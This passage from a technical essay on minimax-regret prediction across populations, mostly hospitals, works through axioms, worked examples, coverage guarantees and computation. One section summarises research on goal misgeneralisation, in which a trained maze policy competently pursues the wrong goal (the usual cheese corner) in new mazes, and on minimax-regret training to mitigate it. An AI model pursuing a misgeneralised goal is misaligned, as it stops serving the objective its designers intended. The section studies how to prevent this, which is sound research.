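Another defence comes from Stoye (2011), who in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* derives the criterion from axioms that include a weaker form of independence. Adding an option must not change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good as the new one. The predictor $f_1$ does not meet this condition, because it is strictly the best in population 1 and shows that a risk of 0 is possible there. An option that is worse than another in every scenario cannot affect the choice. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes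 that minimax regret never produces the decoy effect, in which adding a plainly inferior product makes buyers switch between the other two.

Worst risk violates another of Stoye's axioms, which requires the analyst to choose the same predictor even if a coin toss will later decide whether a fixed fallback replaces it. The fallback can add more risk in one population than in another, just as noise does, and this can change which predictor has the smallest worst risk. The regret criterion satisfies the axiom because the coin toss halves every regret.

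Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, a rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets has the full independence property, and so avoids dependence on the class, only if it amounts to minimising average cost under some fixed weights. An analyst who does not want to fix weights can still use worst risk, which depends on noise, or the gain over a fixed baseline, which depends on the baseline. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight desirable properties. None of the common criteria satisfies all eight, but an iterated form of minimax regret does under certain conditions.

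A reversal as large as the one in the table is less likely with a rich model class. The criterion selects $f_2$ only because the model class contains nothing between $f_1$ and $f_3$. If the analyst could use $f_1$ for a random 45 per cent of cases and $f_3$ for the rest, the regret would be about 0.27 in both populations, well below the 0.5 for $f_2$. With a convex loss such as squared error, averaging the two predictions with the same weights does at least as well.

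Even so, a rich class does not remove the dependence. Suppose the fitting software in the running example restricts slopes to at most 4. The restriction excludes only slopes that the criterion would not have selected, but it raises the lowest attainable risk in population 3 from 1 to 2. Equating the regrets of populations 1 and 3 then gives $(\theta-1)^2 = (\theta-5)^2 - 1$, so the selected slope changes from 3 to 2.875. The analyst should therefore settle the model class, including any limits on coefficients, before comparing candidates.

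Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, raise a newer objection, which applies to rules that specify in advance how a decision will depend on the data. In their example, researchers told a random half of 500 Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home. Each man could then sign his wife up for a job-matching service or take a cash bonus. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, against 1 of the 16 uninformed men. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.041 in favour of providing the information, but the minimax-regret choice is to withhold it. The rule scores each group by its number of sign-ups minus half its size, which gives −8 for the informed men and −7 for the others.

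A policymaker who saw these figures might reasonably abandon the rule. In this application, Lim and Park avoid the problem by computing a confidence interval from the data and then minimising the largest regret over that interval. Fitting a minimax-regret predictor to several populations is closer to their procedure, because the analyst estimates the populations before comparing regrets.

### Low regret with poor predictions

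Regret leaves out the error that no predictor in the class can remove. This is useful when the error comes from random variation in the response, but harder to defend when it comes from a hospital not recording an important test or from a model with the wrong form.

Suppose that a test could explain 8 of the 9 units of noise variance in population 1, but its hospitals do not record it. At a slope of 3, the risk there is 13 and the regret is 4. If the predictor could use the test, the risk would fall to 5, but the regret would still be 4. Regret can also leave out error caused by too simple a model. If the response is $X^2$ and $X$ has a standard normal distribution, the best straight line is flat, with a risk of 2. Its regret relative to other straight lines is zero, although a quadratic would predict perfectly.

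*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* indicates how large such gaps can be. In one experiment, three groups of American adults had separate blocks of survey and medical features for predicting cardiovascular disease. The estimated lowest losses for the groups were 0.323, 0.251 and 0.285. Equalising the excess losses would therefore leave the first group's loss 0.072 higher than the second group's. If poorer patients receive fewer tests, a gap like this may be unfair.

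Switching to worst risk would move the predictor towards population 1 and raise the risk in population 3, without supplying the missing information. It would be better to improve the data or the model, and reporting the lowest attainable risk beside each regret helps show where that is needed. The analyst can also measure regret against the best predictor from a more flexible class than the one in use, so that a poor model form counts as regret. However, this requires another set of estimates, and it cannot show how much an unrecorded test would have helped.

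### Equal regret and unequal harm

A shared score can have the same regret at two hospitals but harm patients at only one. For the reference patient in Ontario, a score of 0.229 has a regret of 0.0037 at both hospitals. Suppose doctors offer extra monitoring to anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 0.25. At the first hospital the true risk is 0.168, so the shared score leads to the right decision. At the second it is 0.290, so doctors using the shared score do not monitor patients who should be monitored.

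The problem here is the loss function, because squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally and does not depend on the threshold. If a loss can represent the consequences of the decision, the analyst should compute the regrets from that loss, so that they measure something closer to harm.

When the same regret is more harmful in one population than in another, the analyst can scale the regrets by stakes $s_k$ and solve

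$$\min_f \max_k \; s_k\,\text{Regret}_k(f).$$

If an error in population 3 is four times as serious as one elsewhere, then $s_3 = 4$ and $s_1 = s_2 = 1$. The scaled regrets of populations 1 and 3 are equal when $\theta - 1 = 2(5 - \theta)$, so the slope rises from 3 to 3.67. Population 3's regret falls from 4 to 1.78, while population 1's rises from 4 to 7.11.

This compromise gives up the advantage of not having to weight the populations. Someone must choose the stakes, and hospitals may argue about them as much as they would about mixture weights. Weighting the regrets also breaks one of the axioms that support minimax expected regret, as *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) points out.

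Dividing each regret by the lowest attainable risk in its population makes the choice depend on noise again, now to the disadvantage of the noisiest population, although the resulting percentages may seem more neutral. In the running example, a regret of 9 in population 1 would count the same as a regret of 1 in population 2 or 3. Populations 2 and 3 then determine the slope, which is 3.5, and population 1's regret rises to 6.25.

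The choice also depends on whether fair treatment is owed to populations or to the individuals in them. The transplant centres that Mo and colleagues study differ about sixfold in size, and the largest-regret criterion gives each centre the same protection. An analyst who thinks every patient should count equally has a reason to prefer an average over patients.

The largest regret does not reflect differences within a population. Suppose an analyst merges populations 1 and 3 in equal shares. The merged population has a best slope of 3, so the minimax-regret slope is 2.5, midway between 3 and population 2's slope of 2. The largest reported regret is 0.25, but the regret for people from population 3 is 6.25. If a hospital contains groups with different needs, the analyst should treat them as separate populations where the data allow it.

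### One unusual population

One small but unusual population can drastically change the minimax-regret answer, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann objected. Mo and colleagues' geometric description of the solution explains why. If the covariates have the same second moments in every population, the minimax-regret coefficients are the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the populations' coefficients. Only populations on the ellipsoid's boundary help determine its centre. With a single slope, the ellipsoid is the interval from the smallest slope to the largest.

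The predictor may depend on only a few populations, even when there are many. Anderson and Zachary prove that when the decision consists of $n$ numbers, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer, provided the set of decisions is convex, the cost or regret functions are quasiconvex and each solution is unique. With 100 hospitals and ten coefficients, the analyst could discard at least 89 hospitals without changing the predictor. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of scenarios.

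A recording error can have the same effect as a real difference between populations. Suppose population 3 records its covariate at half the true value. Its slope then appears to be 10 instead of 5, and its covariate's second moment appears to be 1/4. Its apparent regret is $(\theta-10)^2/4$, which equals population 1's regret at $\theta = 4$, so minimising the largest regret now selects that value. This raises population 1's regret from 4 to 9, although that population's data are correct.

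Errors in the estimated lowest risk matter too. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* lowers each estimate by a margin for uncertainty, which reduced the estimate for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027. This raised the hospital's apparent excess loss by 0.21, which increases its influence on the fit. The paper suggests that such unreliable estimates are a likely reason for its method's poor results in that experiment.

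The criterion is meant to protect populations that differ from the rest, so an unusual population should influence the predictor if it is real. To check whether it is, the analyst can start by refitting the predictor without each binding population in turn and examining the records of any whose removal changes the answer substantially.

When doubts remain, the analyst can limit a population's influence without excluding it. The largest regret is also the largest weighted average of the regrets over all possible mixture weights. The compromise is to allow only weights $q$ from a smaller set $\mathcal Q$:

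$$\min_f \max_{q \in \mathcal Q} \sum_k q_k\,\text{Regret}_k(f).$$

In the running example, the least favourable weights are one half each on populations 1 and 3, so a cap of 0.5 or more on population 3 has no effect. A cap of 0.25 changes the problem to minimising $0.75(\theta-1)^2 + 0.25(\theta-5)^2$, which gives a slope of 2. Population 3's regret rises from 4 to 9 because its data count for less. The cap reduces the effect of an error but does not bound it. If an error raises population 3's slope by one unit, the predictor's slope rises by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and a large enough error can still move it by any amount.

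Anderson and Zachary suggest a version that does not require exact caps. The planner names some core scenarios, attaches more extreme ones to each, and requires each extreme scenario to be no more probable than the core scenario it is attached to. More scenarios then contribute to the answer, and none of the extreme ones can determine it alone. A hospital network could treat its well-documented hospitals as the core and the doubtful ones as extremes. The planner must still decide which scenarios belong in the core. Zhang and colleagues also restrict weights, but they do so to describe which future populations are plausible.

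### The cost to the average

In the running example, the minimax-regret predictor has an average risk of 8.90, against 7.21 for the pooled predictor, so it will do worse on average if the future mix of populations resembles the training data. To judge whether the protection against large regret is worth this loss, the analyst can calculate how far the mix would have to change before the minimax-regret predictor had the lower average risk.

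For any mix of the populations, the average risk is lowest at the weighted mean of the three slopes and rises with the squared distance from it. The minimax-regret slope of 3 therefore does better than the pooled slope of 1.7 when the weighted mean is above their midpoint, 2.35. If populations 1 and 2 keep their two-to-one ratio, this happens once population 3 supplies more than about 28 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent in training. An analyst who considers such a shift very unlikely may not want to accept a higher average risk on the training mix in exchange for full protection.

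A compromise is to minimise the average risk while keeping every regret below a limit $r$:

$$\min_f \sum_k \pi_k R_k(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_k \text{Regret}_k(f) \le r.$$

Agarwal and Zhang note that invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning predictors that also work in unseen settings, can be interpreted as having this form. In the running example, population 3 has the largest regret at the pooled slope, so the slope must be at least $5 - \sqrt r$ to meet the limit.

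| Limit on regret | Slope | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 7.21 |
| 9 | 2 | 7.30 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 7.85 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.90 |

The first reduction in the largest regret, from 10.89 to 9, adds only 0.09 to the average risk, whereas a later one, from 6.25 to 4, adds 1.05. An analyst with a fairly good idea of the future mix of populations might therefore choose a middle limit on the largest regret.

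The drawback is that the training shares matter again. With a limit of 6.25, any slope between 2.5 and 3.5 is acceptable, and the shares determine which one the analyst gets. If populations 1 and 3 exchange shares, the slope moves from 2.5 to 3.5. The analyst also needs to know the minimax regret before choosing a limit, because no shared slope can keep every regret below 4.

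## Stating which future populations are covered

In the running example, the minimax-regret slope of 3 has a regret of at most 4 in each of the three training populations. But analysts often want to use a shared predictor in new populations, such as the patients of a hospital that opens next year. The bound of 4 holds for only some new populations, so the analyst should say which.

### Mixtures of the observed populations

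Suppose a new hospital draws a share $q_k$ of its patients from each observed population $k$, and these patients have the same covariates and responses as others from that population. The hospital's distribution is then the mixture $\sum_k q_k P_k$, where $P_k$ is the distribution of population $k$. Its risk is the weighted average $\sum_k q_k R_k(f)$. Its lowest attainable risk comes from a single predictor $g$ that must serve the whole mixture, and this cannot beat using the best predictor for each part:

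$$\min_g \sum_k q_k R_k(g) \;\ge\; \sum_k q_k \min_g R_k(g).$$

Subtracting the left side from the risk of $f$ gives the regret in the mixture, so

$$\text{Regret}_q(f) \;\le\; \sum_k q_k\,\text{Regret}_k(f) \;\le\; \max_k \text{Regret}_k(f).$$

For a fixed predictor, the risk on a mixture of the observed populations is linear in the mixture weights. The lowest attainable risk is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. The regret is the difference between the two, so it is convex and is largest when one weight is 1 and the mixture is a single observed population. Freni and colleagues prove this result for squared error, extending earlier results for risk and for gain over a baseline. The convexity argument holds for any loss or model class, and the covariate distributions may differ between populations.

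The bound can be loose. If a new hospital takes 70 per cent of its patients from population 1 and 30 per cent from population 3, its best single slope is 2.2, a compromise between the two populations, and the regret of a slope of 3 is only 0.64.

### Weighted averages of the regression functions

A new hospital may also differ from the others in how it treats everyone, and not only in whom it admits. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the target population through its regression function (in their work, a treatment effect), which they assume is a weighted average of the observed ones,

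$$m_Q(x) = \sum_k q_k\, m_k(x),$$

with unknown weights that are the same at every $x$. They also assume that the analyst knows the target's covariate distribution, usually from a sample of people whose outcomes are not yet available.

This is different from mixing whole distributions. If $p_k$ is the covariate density in population $k$, the regression function of a mixture is

$$\frac{\sum_k q_k\, p_k(x)\, m_k(x)}{\sum_k q_k\, p_k(x)},$$

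so the weights on the $m_k$ change with $x$. When one hospital treats mostly young patients and another mostly old ones, a mixture of the two follows the first hospital's regression function for the young and the second's for the old. A fixed weighted average lies between the two functions at every age.

With squared error and a model class that contains all the weighted averages, the regret in the target is

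$$E_Q\Bigl(f(X) - \sum_k q_k\, m_k(X)\Bigr)^2,$$

where $E_Q$ averages over the target's covariates. The expression inside the brackets is linear in the weights, so its square is convex and the maximum again lies at a corner. The analyst only has to check the $K$ observed regression functions, although the set contains infinitely many possible targets.

This guarantee holds whatever the noise in the new population. Freni and colleagues show that, when all populations share a covariate distribution, guarantees on regret and on gain extend to every population whose regression function is in the convex hull, but a guarantee on mean squared error may not. In the running example, the worst-risk slope of 2 has a risk of at most 10 in the observed populations, and therefore in their mixtures. If a new population has slope 1, like population 1, but a noise variance of 16 instead of 9, the worst-risk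 predictor has a risk of 17 there, which exceeds 10. The minimax-regret predictor has a risk of 20, but its regret is 4, which is within its guarantee.

### When the covariates change at deployment

Regret measured on the training covariates can be too low for a target population with different covariates. In the running example, the minimax-regret slope of 3 has a regret of $4(3-5)^2 = 16$ on a new population with slope 5 and $E(X^2) = 4$, even though 5 is one of the observed slopes.

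A new covariate distribution can change the largest regret, but it can change the best predictor only if there is more than one covariate. Suppose three populations have coefficients (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 4) on two independent covariates with mean 0 and variance 1. The minimax-regret coefficients are (2, 1.5), with a regret of 6.25 in each population. If the second covariate instead has a variance of 4 in the target population, the largest regret of this predictor rises to 25. Recalculating the coefficients with that variance gives (2, 1.875) and lowers the largest regret to 18.06. So if the analyst has a sample of the target's covariates, it is worth using that sample to choose the predictor.

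Without such a sample, the analyst can still obtain a bound by assuming that the covariates overlap. Let $B$ be the largest ratio of the target's covariate density to that of any observed population. Zhang and colleagues use the inequality

$$E_Q\, g(X)^2 \;\le\; B\, E_k\, g(X)^2$$

to carry the accuracy of each site's estimates over to the target. Taking $g = f - m_k$ shows that the regret is at most $B$ times the largest observed regret, whatever the weights. If no kind of patient is more than three times as common at the new hospital as at any observed one, the limit of 4 becomes 12. If the new hospital treats patients of an age that some observed hospital never sees, $B$ is infinite and the bound says nothing. The analyst would then have to extrapolate that hospital's regression function.

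A small sample from the target population may give a poor estimate of its covariate distribution. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) allows for this by considering populations whose covariate distribution lies within an adjustable margin of the estimate and whose conditional distribution is a mixture of the sources' conditional distributions.

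### Restricting the weights

If the observed populations differ greatly, protecting against every weighted average of them may be too cautious. The analyst can then cap each population's weight, or impose another of the simple restrictions under which Zhang and colleagues solve the problem explicitly. Each corner of the set of allowed weights defines a weighted average of the observed regression functions. The analyst solves the minimax-regret problem as if these averages were the regression functions of the observed populations.

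In the running example, a cap of 0.5 on each weight has three corners, each splitting the weight equally between two populations. The corresponding slopes are 1.5, 3 and 3.5, so the best choice is the midpoint of 1.5 and 3.5. Other caps work in the same way:

| Cap on each weight | Covered slopes | Chosen slope | Largest covered regret | Regret in population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
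| 0.75 | 1.25 to 4.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 1/3 | 2.67 only | 2.67 | 0 | 5.44 |

Lowering the cap makes the guarantee look better only because it then covers fewer populations. Any cap below 1 excludes populations 1 and 3. At a cap of 1/3, only equal weights remain, and the method returns the equally weighted predictor. A restriction therefore makes sense if the predictor is for a new population that the analyst has reason to think is intermediate, but not if it will also be used for the observed populations.

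Restricting the weights on future regression functions also differs from restricting the weights on the observed regrets. With the observed regrets, a cap of 0.25 on population 3 gave a predictor with slope 2. With future regression functions, the same cap covers populations with slopes from 1 to 2.75 and gives a predictor with slope 1.875. The answers differ because the average of the observed regrets includes the disagreement between the populations, while a future population with an intermediate slope has its own best predictor.

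### Populations outside the hull

A new population with slope 7 has a regret of $(3-7)^2 = 16$ at the minimax-regret slope of 3, four times the guaranteed maximum. The pooled slope of 1.7 gives this population a higher regret of 28.09. But for a new population with slope −1, the pooled slope gives a regret of 7.29, while the minimax-regret slope gives 16. Minimising the largest observed regret therefore has no general advantage over pooling for populations outside the hull.

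The loss does at least grow in a predictable way. Let $R^*$ be the minimax regret and $d$ the root-mean-square distance from the new regression function to the nearest one in the hull. If the covariate distribution is unchanged, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{Regret}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \bigl(\sqrt{R^*} + d\bigr)^2.$$

For slope 7, the nearest covered slope is 5, so $d = 2$ and the bound is exactly 16. For slope 5.5, the bound is 6.25. An analyst who can estimate how far a new population might lie outside the hull can therefore still give a bound.

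When the model has several coefficients, new populations will often fall outside the convex hull of the observed coefficient vectors. The hull of ten hospitals' vectors has at most nine dimensions, so if the model has ten coefficients, a new hospital's vector will almost certainly lie outside it. However, some populations outside the hull still have a regret of at most $R^*$. If the second moments are the same everywhere, this limit holds throughout the enclosing ellipsoid that Mo and colleagues use to describe the solution. In the example with two covariates, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 2.5 around (2, 1.5). A new population with coefficients (4, 3) is outside the triangle formed by the three observed populations, but its regret is 6.25, which equals $R^*$.

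The analyst can also define the covered set by distance. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) describes two alternatives to the hull: a ball around an average of the source distributions, and the set of distributions within a given distance of every source. We can apply both to slopes. A ball around the average slope of 2.67 needs a radius of 4.33 to include slope 7. The centre of the ball minimises the largest regret whatever the radius, so the method returns the equally weighted predictor, whose largest regret at this radius is 18.8. If the new slope must instead be within 3 of every observed slope, the set covers only slopes from 2 to 4, which excludes populations 1 and 3.

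Distance is the natural choice when there is only one source, because the hull is then a single point. *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes for 9,755 cardiac-arrest patients in an American registry to make predictions for Singapore, Japan and Korea. The Asian registries lack some of the American variables, such as the dose of adrenaline and the acidity of the blood. The method assumes that the outcome depends on the full set of variables in the same way everywhere, which nobody can check at the new sites without the missing variables. It allows the distribution of the missing variables, given the recorded ones, to differ from the American one by up to a chosen distance. In all three countries, the predictor's calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, was at least 45 per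 cent below that of the best alternative. The method maximises the smallest gain over predicting zero, so the result supports using distance to describe future populations but does not test the regret criterion.

### When the observed populations are a random sample

With enough observed populations, the analyst may be able to cover future populations that are not mixtures of them. Mo and colleagues treat the $K$ observed populations as independent random draws from a larger collection and ask how the fitted predictor performs in the worst population of the whole collection.

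For a predictor with parameters $\theta$, let $\mathcal R(\theta)$ be the largest regret over every population that could occur, and let $R_\xi(\theta)$ be its regret in a randomly drawn one. The largest regret in the sample can never exceed $\mathcal R(\theta)$, so it tends to be too optimistic. How far it falls short depends on how often populations close to the worst turn up. The paper's tail condition requires that, for every $\theta$,

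$$\Pr\bigl\{\mathcal R(\theta) - R_\xi(\theta) \le \nu t\bigr\} \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-t^\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le t \le t_0.$$

$\nu$ sets the scale, and $\alpha$ describes how rare near-worst populations may be. For small $t$, the right-hand side is about $t^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ allows these populations to be rarer.

For one fixed predictor, the effect of $K$ follows directly. Each draw misses the range within $\nu t$ of the worst regret with probability at most $e^{-t^\alpha}$, so all $K$ draws miss it with probability at most $e^{-K t^\alpha}$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $t$ gives $t = (\log 20 / K)^{1/\alpha}$. With 95 per cent confidence, the largest observed regret is then within $\nu t$ of the true maximum, where $t$ takes these values:

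| $\alpha$ | 25 populations | 100 populations | 400 populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Halving the shortfall takes $2^\alpha$ times as many populations, or twice as many when $\alpha = 1$ and 32 times as many when $\alpha = 5$. The exponent $\alpha$ tends to rise with the number of coefficients. If the populations' coefficient vectors are spread evenly over a $p$-dimensional ball and the covariates are uncorrelated with equal variances, a geometric calculation gives $\alpha = (p+1)/2$. The three rows then correspond to one, five and nine coefficients.

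The theorem itself must hold for the fitted predictor, which depends on the sample, so it has to control all predictors at once. It bounds the amount by which the fitted predictor's worst regret exceeds the lowest possible. The bound is the sum of a term for sampling error within populations and a term of order

$$\left(\frac{C \log(K/C)}{K}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the model class and equals $p$ for linear regression. Up to logarithms, this is $K^{-1/\alpha}$. More records from the same hospitals reduce only the sampling error. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 records per population, raising the number of populations from 25 to 400 lowered the worst regret across 10,000 new populations from the same collection.

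The number of hospitals sampled matters because a small sample can miss a rare type. Suppose 1 hospital in 100 has slope 5 and the rest have slopes between 1 and 2. A random sample of 25 hospitals has a 78 per cent chance of containing none with slope 5, and the analyst needs 299 hospitals for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the sample contains none but includes slopes 1 and 2, the chosen slope is 1.5 and the largest observed regret is 0.25. In the hospitals with slope 5, the regret is 12.25.

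The guarantee also assumes that the hospitals were sampled at random, which is rarely true in practice. For their kidney-transplant analysis, Mo and colleagues chose the 100 centres with the best data out of more than 200. Centres with poor records may also differ in their patients or care, so the guarantee would not cover the centres left out.

Non-random sampling is a more serious problem when it excludes a type of hospital than when it under-represents it. The largest regret depends on which populations can occur, not on how often they do, so an under-represented type can still be found with a larger sample. If hospitals with slope 5 were half as likely to enter the sample, the analyst would need about 600 hospitals instead of 299. If they never share data, no sample will include one, however large it is. Hospitals in the same chain may also follow the same protocols, so 50 of them may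 provide little more information than one. The guarantee for mixtures of the observed populations avoids these problems because it does not depend on how the populations came to be in the data.

### When one choice is nearly best everywhere

If the minimax regret is close to zero, one predictor is nearly as good as the best predictor for each covered population, and the guarantee is much stronger. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, provides an example.

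*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese. A policy, the rule that chooses the mouse's moves, may then keep heading for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Each maze corresponds to a population, and regret is the difference between the best possible reward in that maze and the reward the policy earns.

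Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $a$ of the training mazes distinguishes the two goals, meaning that a policy heading for the corner can lose more than $C$ there. If training only brings the average reward to within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum, and $a \le \varepsilon$, it may produce a policy that always pursues the corner. For example, if 1 per cent of training mazes distinguish the goals and $C = 0.5$, a policy within 0.01 of the best training average can lose more than 0.5 when every maze it later meets distinguishes them. The proof of this result shows that such a policy is possible, not that training will find it.

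If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any later distribution over the same mazes. The minimax regret is zero because the policy observes the maze and can act optimally in each one. The policy's largest regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and its average regret under the later distribution cannot exceed its largest regret.

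The theorem depends on the policy observing the maze, which removes any conflict between mazes, just as giving a predictor the population's identity as an input removes any conflict between populations. It also assumes that later mazes belong to the specified set. To apply it, the designers must be able to train in the distinguishing mazes and have a reliable reward there. A hospital network that cannot collect outcomes from unusual hospitals would not meet these requirements.

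In the experiments, practical training fell short of the theorem. Training on randomly drawn mazes led to goal misgeneralisation in two of three environments until about 10 per cent of the mazes distinguished the goals. Methods that replay high-regret mazes worked when only 1 per cent did in the cheese-in-the-corner environment. The most capable method, which also modified mazes and used exact values of the best attainable reward, worked even at 1 in 100,000. But when it had to estimate the best attainable reward from past attempts, it did worse than training on randomly drawn mazes in the most complex environment. Methods that only replay mazes also failed when those that distinguished the goals were too rare to find, much as a sample of hospitals can miss a rare type.

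If the policy cannot observe the maze, different mazes may require incompatible actions, as with populations in real conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens by the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest average regret that any single policy can reach on the later distribution. The running example shows how much this can matter for a slope of 3, whose largest regret is 4:

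| Future mix of populations 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest average regret | Guaranteed limit on excess over the best shared slope | Actual excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.41 | 2.59 | 1.69 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The slope of 3 is the best shared choice for an equal mix of populations 1 and 3, which is the least favourable mix. For other mixes, it may be much worse than the best choice. If the minimax regret were 0.01, the slope would be at most 0.01 worse than the best choice for any mix.

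## Computing the predictor exactly for squared error and log loss

An analyst can compute the minimax-regret predictor exactly for squared error if the populations share a covariate distribution and the model class is rich enough. The predictor is then a weighted average of the populations' regression functions, and standard software can find the weights. Log loss, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, also gives a weighted average, but generally with different weights.

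### The smallest enclosing ball

Write $\|g\|^2 = E\,g(X)^2$ for the average squared size of a function over the common covariates. If the model class contains the regression functions, the regret of $f$ in population $k$ is $\|f - m_k\|^2$, a squared distance. We can therefore treat each regression function as a point. A predictor whose largest regret is $R$ lies within $\sqrt R$ of every point, so a ball of that radius around it contains them all. Minimising the largest regret means finding the smallest such ball:

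$$\min_{f,\,R}\; R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f - m_k\|^2 \le R \;\text{ for every } k.$$

This ball's centre is the minimax-regret predictor, and its squared radius is the minimax regret $R^*$. In the running example, the points are the slopes 1, 2 and 5 on a line. The ball is the interval from 1 to 5, with centre 3 and squared radius 4.

For linear predictors, this is the enclosing ellipsoid that Mo and colleagues describe, which is a ball if the covariates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to any convex model class that contains the regression functions, so the points can be functions of any shape. Their proof adapts Elzinga and Hearn's 1972 proof for enclosing points in ordinary space.

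There is only one smallest ball. If two different centres $f$ and $g$ both had largest regret $R$, their midpoint would do better, because for every $k$

$$\Bigl\|\tfrac{f+g}{2} - m_k\Bigr\|^2 = \tfrac12\|f-m_k\|^2 + \tfrac12\|g-m_k\|^2 - \tfrac14\|f-g\|^2 < R.$$

The centre also lies in the convex hull of the regression functions. If a predictor is outside the hull, moving it to the nearest point of the hull brings it closer to every regression function.

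### From the ball to the weights

Since the centre is a weighted average of the regression functions, the analyst only needs to find the weights. For mixture weights $q$, let $m_q = \sum_k q_k m_k$. Expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_k q_k \|f - m_k\|^2 = \|f - m_q\|^2 + V(q), \qquad V(q) = \sum_k q_k \|m_k - m_q\|^2.$$

The quantity $V(q)$ is the weighted spread of the regression functions around their average. It does not depend on $f$, and the other term is zero when $f = m_q$. So $V(q)$ is the average regret of the best single predictor for the weights $q$.

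An average cannot exceed a maximum, so every predictor's largest regret is at least $V(q)$, whatever the weights. Therefore $V(q) \le R^*$. Because the average regret is convex in $f$ and linear in $q$, the minimax theorem guarantees that some weights attain equality:

$$R^* = \max_q V(q).$$

These are the least favourable weights. Three mixes from the running example show how the spread depends on them:

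| Weights on populations 1, 2 and 3 | Best single slope | Spread $V(q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (training shares) | 1.7 | 1.41 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 (least favourable) | 3 | 4 |

To compute the spread, let $\Gamma$ be the $K \times K$ matrix of average products $\Gamma_{kl} = E\,m_k(X)\,m_l(X)$, and let $d$ be the vector of its diagonal entries. Then

$$V(q) = d^{\mathsf T} q - q^{\mathsf T} \Gamma q,$$

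and the analyst maximises this over non-negative weights that sum to one. This is the dual of the ball problem. It is a quadratic programme, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the restrictions are linear. Since $q^{\mathsf T}\Gamma q = \|m_q\|^2$ is never negative, $V$ is concave and a solver cannot get stuck at a false peak. There are only $K$ unknowns, however complicated the regression functions are. Zhang and colleagues call the result a closed-form solution, although with more than a few populations the weights usually have to come from software.

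Without its linear term $d^{\mathsf T}q$, the same programme gives the baseline-gain predictor for a zero baseline. Mo and colleagues show that this predictor's weights minimise $q^{\mathsf T}\Gamma q$, the squared size of the average, which pulls the predictor towards zero. The linear term offsets this pull by shifting weight towards populations with large regression functions.

The spread also gives a quick estimate of the minimax regret. It equals $\tfrac12\sum_{k,l} q_k q_l \|m_k - m_l\|^2$, so it depends only on distances between pairs of populations. Let $D$ be the largest squared distance between any two. Putting half the weight on each of the two farthest populations gives a spread of at least $D/4$. Replacing every distance between different populations by the largest gives an upper bound, so

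$$\frac{D}{4} \;\le\; R^* \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{2K}\,D.$$

The minimax regret is therefore between a quarter and a half of the largest squared distance between any two regression functions. With two populations, it is exactly a quarter of that squared distance.

### Which populations receive weight

At the solution, the weighted average of the regrets equals $R^*$ and no regret exceeds $R^*$, so every population with a positive weight has a regret of exactly $R^*$. A population strictly inside the ball therefore has weight zero, and removing it would not change the predictor.

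Take three populations with two independent covariates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and coefficients (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3). The matrix and its diagonal are

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 16 & 8 \\ 0 & 8 & 13 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 16 \\ 13 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the spread is

$$V(q) = 16q_2 + 13q_3 - 16q_2^2 - 16q_2q_3 - 13q_3^2.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $q_2$ and $q_3$ to zero gives $q_2 = (1-q_3)/2$ and $18q_3 = 5$. The weights are therefore 13/36, 13/36 and 5/18, and the centre is (2, 5/6). The squared distance from the centre is $4 + 25/36 = 169/36$ for each of the first two points and $(13/6)^2 = 169/36$ for the third, so all three populations attain the largest regret, about 4.69. The largest squared distance between two points is 16, so the quick bounds put the minimax regret between 4 and 5.33.

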